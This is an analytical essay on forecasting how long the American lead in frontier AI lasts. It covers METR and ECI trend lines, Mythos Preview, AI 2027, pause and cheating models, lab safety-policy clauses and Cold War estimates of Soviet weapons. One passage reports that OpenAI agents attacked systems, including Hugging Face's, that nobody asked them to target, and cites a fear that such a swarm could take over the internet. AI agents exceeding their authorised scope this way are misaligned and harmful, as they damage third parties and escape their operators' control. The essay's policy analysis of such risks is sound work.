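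Knowing the data well didn't help one METR researcher much. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes the researcher's forecast from the start of 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the researcher raised that to 24 in case the faster recent pace was the true trend. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half of that, and the researcher judged the forecast too low.

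On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours from the model's scores on other tests. METR could not properly check this prediction with its existing tasks, because its measurements become unreliable at 16 hours. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In their account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult, which is a problem for forecasters too.

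Critics have other reasons to think the line is misleading. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task, that none involves working with anyone else, and that the people who supplied the human times were a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the line with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. METR's own new tests also support the criticism. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

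The seven-month line therefore underestimated what models could do on the tidy tasks that METR uses, while the faster lines seem to overestimate what they can do in ordinary work. The first error matters more to an official who wants to know when a rival's models could write attack code, and the second to one who wants to know when they could run a research programme.

### The ECI line and Mythos Preview

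ECI trends cover subjects beyond software. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended the trend by three years to get about 4.4 units in October 2028, then converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is wide partly because the conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.1 units, or about two months of progress, changes the predicted horizon by around 45%.

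They also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, a date they picked as the hardest case. Its prediction for the following year would have been slightly too low. When they searched the historical data for a bend, they found one in spring 2024, after which the slope roughly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the same search also found a bend 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

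In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used a private version of the index to check whether progress had sped up again, comparing the pace before and after a chosen model. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart, so it's a poor guide to any lasting pace. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, but Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1 point above it. Mythos Preview also belonged to a new, more expensive tier, and a company that starts selling a bigger kind of model can get a one-time jump without improving any faster afterwards.

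Anthropic's chart includes only Anthropic's models, and a company can rise steeply on such a chart by catching up with its competitors. *How good is Mythos?*, published in May 2026, compares Mythos Preview with the whole industry. It estimates an ECI score between 160.4 and 161.5, one to two months ahead of the general trend, so by this measure the ECI trend line predicted the score well. The lead may be overstated, because the calculation dates Mythos Preview from its announcement and other models from their general release.

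Estimates of hacking ability differed more. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.4 months ahead. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead.

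Much of the difference comes from which version of Mythos Preview people tested. Some early evaluations used an unfinished version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. *How good is Mythos?* reported that no model had completed AISI's harder cyber range, Cooling Tower, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

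The two analyses also differ on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to crash programs through known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, which *How good is Mythos?* presented as the strongest evidence against a jump. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already near the highest achievable score, in which case CyberGym can't reveal a jump. The new tests that Epoch AI added, including ExploitBench, still had room for higher scores.

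Epoch AI's later evidence makes a real jump in AI's ability to write attacks more likely than not. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws, which is a separate skill, is weaker. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of access to its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, software that has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

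In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models that Anthropic had not released, and the faster rise continues when they are counted. Without them, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still believe that scores jumped once with Mythos and then rose at the old pace.

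METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning about its causes from the public version. The speed-up is therefore better established than its cause. A foreign analyst who fitted a line to Anthropic's public models would have missed the change or mistaken it for a one-off.

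### AI 2027 as a set of forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, summarises it. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better models that speed it up further. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and becomes far more capable than people by early 2028.

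The forecast behind the story starts from a trend line like METR's, but each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and the time then shrinks by 10% with each doubling, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Small changes to that 10% can move the final date by years but barely change the early part of the curve, which is the only part anyone has observed.

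Some of the scenario's claims about China can already be checked. In it, China's leading developer is about six months behind in mid-2026, and China holds around 12% of the world's AI compute. CAISI estimated that July that GLM-5.2 was also six months behind, and Epoch AI's October figure for China's share of compute was about 10%. These are good results for a forecast made more than a year earlier, although a six-month lag was already a common estimate when the scenario was published.

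In the scenario, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027, a date that hasn't arrived yet, and stays almost level from then on. American agencies say Chinese developers have been keeping up through distillation. Distillation and theft both let a follower benefit from the leader's compute, but stolen weights would give it the whole model at once, so a forecaster can't simply substitute one for the other.

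In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario for the years to 2026 that was right about much of the rise of chatbots. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda that didn't happen.

The group graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 and judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Observer considers the scenario's account of agents a success, since agents disappointed shoppers but were very useful to programmers. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed the scenario as fiction, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. Naam objects that the OpenAI data on real tasks fell well short of the scenario's curve.

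By November, however, Mowshowitz put the doubling of Anthropic's pace several months ahead of the scenario. Both he and Naam can be right, because AI can make researchers much faster by doing many short tasks while still failing at long, untidy ones. The scenario assumes that the two improve together.

The group's dates have moved in both directions:

| When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|
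| April 2025 | AI that can program without human help | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that can program without human help | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| February 2026 | AGI | 2029–2032 |
| November 2026 | AI that can do all AI research | 2027, at roughly even odds or better |

The December dates come from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which attributes the delay to a new model that allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The last row is inferred from Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, which puts the chance slightly below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the group. In under a year, the group moved its date for automating all of AI research to at least three years before the date it had given for automating programming, an easier milestone.

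Mowshowitz complains that many people who changed their dates in November were reacting to information they should have accounted for months earlier. Revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but dates that swing this far are a weak basis for a policy that takes years to carry out. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for such forecasts the way military planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest deciding in advance which events would force a rethink, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own.

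### The mathematics results of 2026

The median forecast among LEAP experts was a 20% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. The forecast's Brier score is therefore 0.64, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

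The people AI Digest surveyed had predicted the 2025 record on FrontierMath almost exactly. But a score on problems with known answers doesn't show how much better a model must become to solve one that nobody has solved. METR's scale doesn't show this either, because it rates each task by how long a person takes to finish it, and no person had ever finished this one.

Steady progress can also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving some theorem. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points raises the chance to about 1 in 1,000, and a gain of 800 raises it to about 1 in 100. Someone watching a few attempts would probably still see only failures. Another 400 points raise the chance to about 1 in 11, and a handful of attempts may then produce a proof. If many open problems are about equally hard for AI, models will start solving them at about the same time,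 even though the slope of the underlying line hasn't changed.

Mathematics is also prone to surprises because developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer. The Riemann proof, for example, was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hacking is similar, since an attack either works or fails. A rival's models are therefore more likely to surprise outsiders in these subjects than in work that depends on judgment, where METR still finds AI weak.

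### Jumps at other technological frontiers

Sudden advances are common outside AI too. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million records of electronic components, such as memory chips and voltage regulators. For each capability, they tracked the best products on sale each year and counted a rise of about 26% or more as a substantial advance. In 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78% of the bursts of progress lasted a single year. When they followed an advance for three years, an average of 79% of the gain came in the first year. Their method of tracking the best products creates some sudden jumps by itself, so these figures probably exaggerate how sudden the changes were.

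The researchers then tried to predict the years in which 204 capabilities would advance. A simple model used only the frontier's history, including its recent gains and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty facts about the rest of the market, including competition between manufacturers, the spread of products behind the best ones, and three measures the paper labels "challenger" variables. Both models forecast each year using only data from earlier years.

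The additional information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured how often each model ranked a case with an advance above a case without one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The larger model did so about 4 percentage points less often on average. It was also overconfident, since advances came only 10% of the time when it gave them a 30–40% chance.

This is some evidence that the field behind the leader doesn't help predict when the leader will next jump. But M'Hamdi and Jeong didn't test the runner-up's position separately. They added all twenty facts at once, so one useful signal could have been lost among the others. Electronic parts also differ from AI models, which developers release every few weeks and can copy from one another. Still, the most likely reason for the failure is that a model with many inputs easily fits coincidences when it has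 only 270 advances to learn from. That problem applies to AI too, because the frontier has had far fewer jumps.

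## Models of how long a lead lasts

A trend line tracks one developer at a time, so it leaves out what a follower learns from the leader. Mathematical models can include this learning, and analysts can use them to estimate how long a leader could stop before a rival caught up, or how the gap would change if the leader only slowed down.

### A leader, a follower and diffusion

In the simplest useful model, the leader advances at speed v, the follower's own research advances at speed w, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G every month:

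dG/dt = v − w − δG

As an illustration with invented numbers, let the leader gain one unit a month. The follower's own research gains half a unit, and diffusion closes 8% of the gap (δ = 0.08). While the gap is small there is little to copy, so the leader pulls away. The gap stops growing once diffusion makes up the whole difference in speed:

G = (v − w) / δ = 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25 units

The leader took 6.25 months to cover that distance, so the calendar lag is 6.25 months. If the leader now stops, the follower draws level after

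T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/w) = 12.5 × ln 2 ≈ 8.7 months.

Catching up takes longer than the lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes. By the end, the follower relies almost entirely on its own research.

The lag would be a poor warning sign during such a halt. It would rise gradually from 6.25 to 8.7 months, because the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy, and then drop to zero on the day the follower caught up.

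The lag can also mislead when AI speeds up research. Suppose new AI tools double the leader's speed but do nothing for the follower's own research. That doubling is close to the 1.9-fold rise that METR's investigation found in Anthropic's index scores.

| Months after the leader doubles its speed | Gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 units | 6.25 months | 8.7 months |
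| 3 | 8.9 units | 5.9 months | 11.1 months |
| 6 | 11.0 units | 5.5 months | 12.7 months |
| 12 | 14.0 units | 7.0 months | 14.7 months |
| Eventually | 18.75 units | 9.4 months | 17.3 months |

For about five months, the lag shrinks while the gap grows. The wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so it speeds up too, and it is still reaching capability levels that the leader passed at its old, slower pace. An analyst who watched only the lag would think the follower was catching up. The lag that AISI measured in hacking did shrink by mid-2026, while Anthropic was speeding up, but it would also have shrunk if the follower had really been catching up.

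If the tools also doubled the follower's research, the lag and the catch-up time would both return to their original values, so the leader gains lasting time only from tools it can keep to itself.

### An agreement that weakens with time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses the same kind of equation to study a pause agreed between two countries. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader gets through this period in 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and a country needs four times the compute to double its research speed.

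In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan chooses the follower's other parameters to match them. With those parameters, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. That share is sensitive to the starting lag. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, it would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

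During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. The gap between the models would stay the same, but the follower would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months after two, a decline that Gan calls the agreement's clock.

To find out when the clock runs out, Gan gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2 to the cheat and 0.6 to the country left waiting. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, both countries end up in the race. When p is the chance of discovery, cheating doesn't pay as long as

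1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which means p must be at least 32%. Inspectors can reach 32% with few discoveries if they have 12 months, but they need more inspections as the time shrinks. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, that budget is enough only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

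| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research matches about 1/14 of the leader's compute | 8.0 |
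| The follower's own research matches about 1/6 of the leader's compute | 2.5 |

The last two rows of the table matter most for the United States and China. In the main version of the model, the follower's own research is only as strong as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Published counts put China's compute at about 6% to 14% of America's. If research strength follows those counts, the rows nearer the bottom of the table are more realistic, and a pause would become unstable within months.

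Gan also compares ways to lengthen the follower's catch-up time. Halving diffusion lengthens it from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. This result seems to favour measures against distillation over chip controls, but it depends on the assumption that the follower gets most of its progress from diffusion.

The value of using up a lead on safety research depends heavily on whether the follower's AI is still dangerous after the leader finishes. In Gan's scenario, if the leader's arrival at the top level removes that danger, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% in an unrestrained race to 29%. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

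The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in the main version, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the top level first, in month 39.6. How long the leader can pause before being overtaken therefore matters only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

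### Hidden progress makes cheating more tempting

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (standing still) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the better company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

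In the simplest version, the risk has a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety:

| Risk of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not an unconditional race |

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing together. The upper one is what a company gives up by slowing down alone. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

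Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on what the companies expect each other to do. In one example, a company with a small lead can slow to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival would race regardless, the leader races, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down 0.3396.

In the pacing outcome, the company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and after that both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader therefore has to give up its lead to get the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies, but they think it may also apply to the United States and China.

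They then add a deployment lag, L, before a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A company that breaks the agreement can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps once the rival starts racing too. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails at any lag. Between the two thresholds, it fails once the lag exceeds a maximum, and above the upper threshold it can survive any lag.

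The maximum lag can be very sensitive to the risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of racing multiplies a company's profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 45%, that safety advances at half of racing speed, and that companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.5 a year. If being ahead of safety carries a 20% risk of disaster a year, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about three months. At 26%, it gives 14 months. A small disagreement about the risk could therefore lead people to opposite conclusions about whether a secret six-month project would break an agreement.

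Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies who can see models before release. That shortens the time a cheat has without forcing anyone to publish a dangerous model.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei's essays on pacing rely on an estimate of the lead more openly than any other policy proposal. In the September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

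The plan has three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The lead matters for the second, because Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

That limit would be exact if the follower moved at the leader's old speed and learned nothing from the leader. With diffusion, a leader that slows down also slows its follower. The simple model gives very different answers for the same 6.25-month lag, depending on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion:

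| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Result if the leader slows by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.6 months | Stays ahead, by about 5.5 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months | Stays ahead, by about 3 months |
| 10% | 6.6 months | Loses the lead after 22 months |

If AI would reach a critical level in two years at full speed, then in the middle row a leader that slowed by a third would get there in three years, still about three and a half months ahead. It would have gained the extra year that Amodei wants while losing less than three months of its lead. In the bottom row, the same policy would let the rival overtake the leader before the leader reached that level.

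The writer mtslive notes in *America First* that the missing measurement is how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, American companies might slow the whole field without waiting for a treaty, though mtslive describes this as speculation. The American crackdown on distillation may provide some evidence.

mtslive also suggests that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work as much. This would leave followers with less to copy. But it would lengthen the deployment lag, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes it easier for one of those companies to cheat on the others. Evaluators inside the companies could resolve the conflict if they really saw everything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators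 in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The November essay proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. In the simple model, even a complete six-week halt would shrink the gap only from 6.25 units to 4.9, and the leader would slowly regain the difference. Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work, so its lead should shrink by less.

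OpenAI has also slowed down. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's own safety standards. A company can evidently take some precautions without first estimating its lead.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written rivals into their safety policies. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has three clauses of this kind, and OpenAI added one to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025:

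| Clause | Evidence about rivals | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Anthropic delays until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic matches or exceeds their protection, and delays until it can |
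| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirmation that the risks have really changed | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

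Only the clause about being in the lead requires a forecast of when rivals will catch up. The next two clauses require knowing about rivals' safeguards, which outsiders find harder to test than capabilities. OpenAI's clause depends on a release, which everyone can see. OpenAI also promises to check, before relaxing anything, that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

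Under Anthropic's policy, the promise to delay does not apply when the company lacks clear evidence about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's policy keeps existing requirements in place when the company lacks evidence that the risks have changed. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

The clause about being in the lead became more than hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic defines "highly capable" AI as AI that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for the pace of progress, basing this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

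If Anthropic expects to have such a model very soon, whether it must delay depends on its competitors. In May, Amodei estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind. With a lead that short, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a similar model. The promise to delay therefore probably won't bind Anthropic unless its lead over other American companies grows much larger.

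In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but on balance it prefers honesty about the constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

OpenAI's clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

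### How large a lead would be enough

Every version of this argument assumes that a lead can be large enough for the leader to slow down. Qian found that nobody in Washington would say how large, and that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Without a stated target, a policy of widening the lead first can postpone the slowdown indefinitely.

Some of the replies concern modest precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, against a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that means losing 2% of the compute, and training compute grows fourfold a year, the formula for converting compute into time gives a delay of about five days. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold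 China back. These are good answers to someone who opposes safety tests because of China, but they don't settle whether the United States could slow down for a year without losing its lead.

A better reply to Qian is that the question has an answer once someone says what the time is for. Turning the catch-up formula around gives the gap that a leader needs before a halt of T months:

G = (w/δ) × (e^(δT) − 1)

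For a one-year halt, the leader would need a lead of about 6 months if diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, 10 months if it supplies half, and 12 months if it supplies a tenth, using the three follower types in the earlier table. Published estimates of the American lead run from about four to nine months, so the present lead might be long enough for a one-year halt, but only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. If the leader instead slowed by a third, it would need no minimum lead when diffusion supplies 80% or half of the follower's progress.

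Qian would probably not be satisfied, because the essay argues that numbers don't determine these decisions. People who accept that China trails on benchmarks still cite its electricity, engineers or success at selling open models as new reasons why the lead is too small. A formula can't remove that fear, but if a government stated how long a slowdown it wanted and what lead it would require, it would find it harder to raise the requirement later. Anthropic could do the same, since its own clause depends on a "significant lead" but gives no figure in months.

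## What the archives show about estimates of rival weapons

Deciding how much of a lead to give up requires a forecast of when the rival will catch up, and few forecasts about AI are old enough to check. The record for weapons is much longer, and the US government has declassified many of the estimates its intelligence agencies made of the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. In the two best-known cases, the agencies erred in opposite directions. They thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one almost four years earlier. In February 1960 they expected that by mid-1961 the Soviets would have at least 140 missiles able to reach the United States, but by September 1961 they had cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

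### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would "never" match the achievement, according to War on the Rocks. The official estimates were less extreme. They came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon part of the newly founded CIA. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them up to the Soviet test, and Burr (2009), in a collection of documents for the National Security Archive, adds the one that followed it:

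| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1 July 1949 | The same |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust between Japan and Alaska on 3 September, and Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. The last estimate in the table therefore came out while American laboratories were already analysing the dust.

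In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most probably need another five years to build an atomic bomb. They needed less than 14 months. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate was off by only "a few months". That is roughly true if measured from mid-1950, but the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had called that date only "remotely possible". The 1946 forecast was the vaguest and the least wrong. Steury observes that further analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate.

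The analysts had little direct evidence, because Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on the subject and the secret police ran the bomb factories. So they looked at what a bomb requires, starting with uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on rich ore, containing 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1–2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets would run short.

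The analysts based their timetable on the American program. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, which the United States had achieved in December 1942, 31 months before its first bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts gave as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. They expected the ore shortage to delay it well beyond that.

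There was good evidence that the Soviet Union was not short of uranium. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States produced 3–5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was turning ore into uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for 60 tons of metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures, and shipping documents later showed calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

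At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have needed less than four years to use up all the uranium the analysts thought they had. The analysts kept their figure for the reserves and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly, when they could have concluded that the figure was too low. Someone who dismissed a strong Chinese AI model because they thought China had too few chips would be making the same mistake.

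In July 1948, the CIA raised its estimate of the uranium reserves and raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but it did not change the date it expected for the first bomb. The State Department's comments on the July 1949 estimate put Soviet supplies at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. More than 80% came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, so surveys of Soviet territory had missed most of the ore the Soviets were using.

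The analysts also tracked the wrong type of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium for a bomb needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. By July 1949 they had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, and they calculated that it could not yield a bomb before mid-1951. They had heard no rumours of suitable graphite, though they did not rule it out. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the Soviets had decided to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor.

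Espionage, the usual explanation for the early Soviet test, accounts for at most about half of the error in the American estimate. Soviet spies had penetrated the American project, and CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that Moscow had gained nothing from the spying. Burr estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Subtracting two years from the estimated date of mid-1953 gives mid-1951, which is still nearly two years after the test. The Soviets also benefited from captured German scientists, information that the Americans had published after the war, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

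After the test, American analysts went from underestimating Soviet progress to overestimating it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets began long-range ICBM tests in August 1957. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) records that in December the American agencies changed their estimated date for the first usable Soviet missiles from 1960–61 to an earlier window, between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

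US intelligence agencies published their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, which give the agencies' joint view and let any agency record its disagreement in a footnote. CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the Soviets would have up to 10 missiles at first, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the start, between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Eight months later, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) forecast the initial force for 1959, 100 missiles for 1960, and 500 for 1961 or 1962.

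The analysts chose the numbers 10, 100 and 500 arbitrarily to express how fast Soviet industry could make and deploy missiles if Moscow wanted them, and the 1958 estimate includes a note warning readers of this. Anyone who quoted the estimate as a prediction of 500 missiles by 1961 mistook Soviet capacity for Soviet intentions.

From February 1960 the agencies did forecast the size of the Soviet force. These are their successive figures for missiles ready on launchers in mid-1961:

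| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "no more than a few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | – | About 50 |

Forecasts for later years fell just as sharply. In August 1960 the CIA expected 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200, and the Air Force expected 700. By September 1961 the main estimate for mid-1963 was 75–125, and the Air Force's was about 250. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

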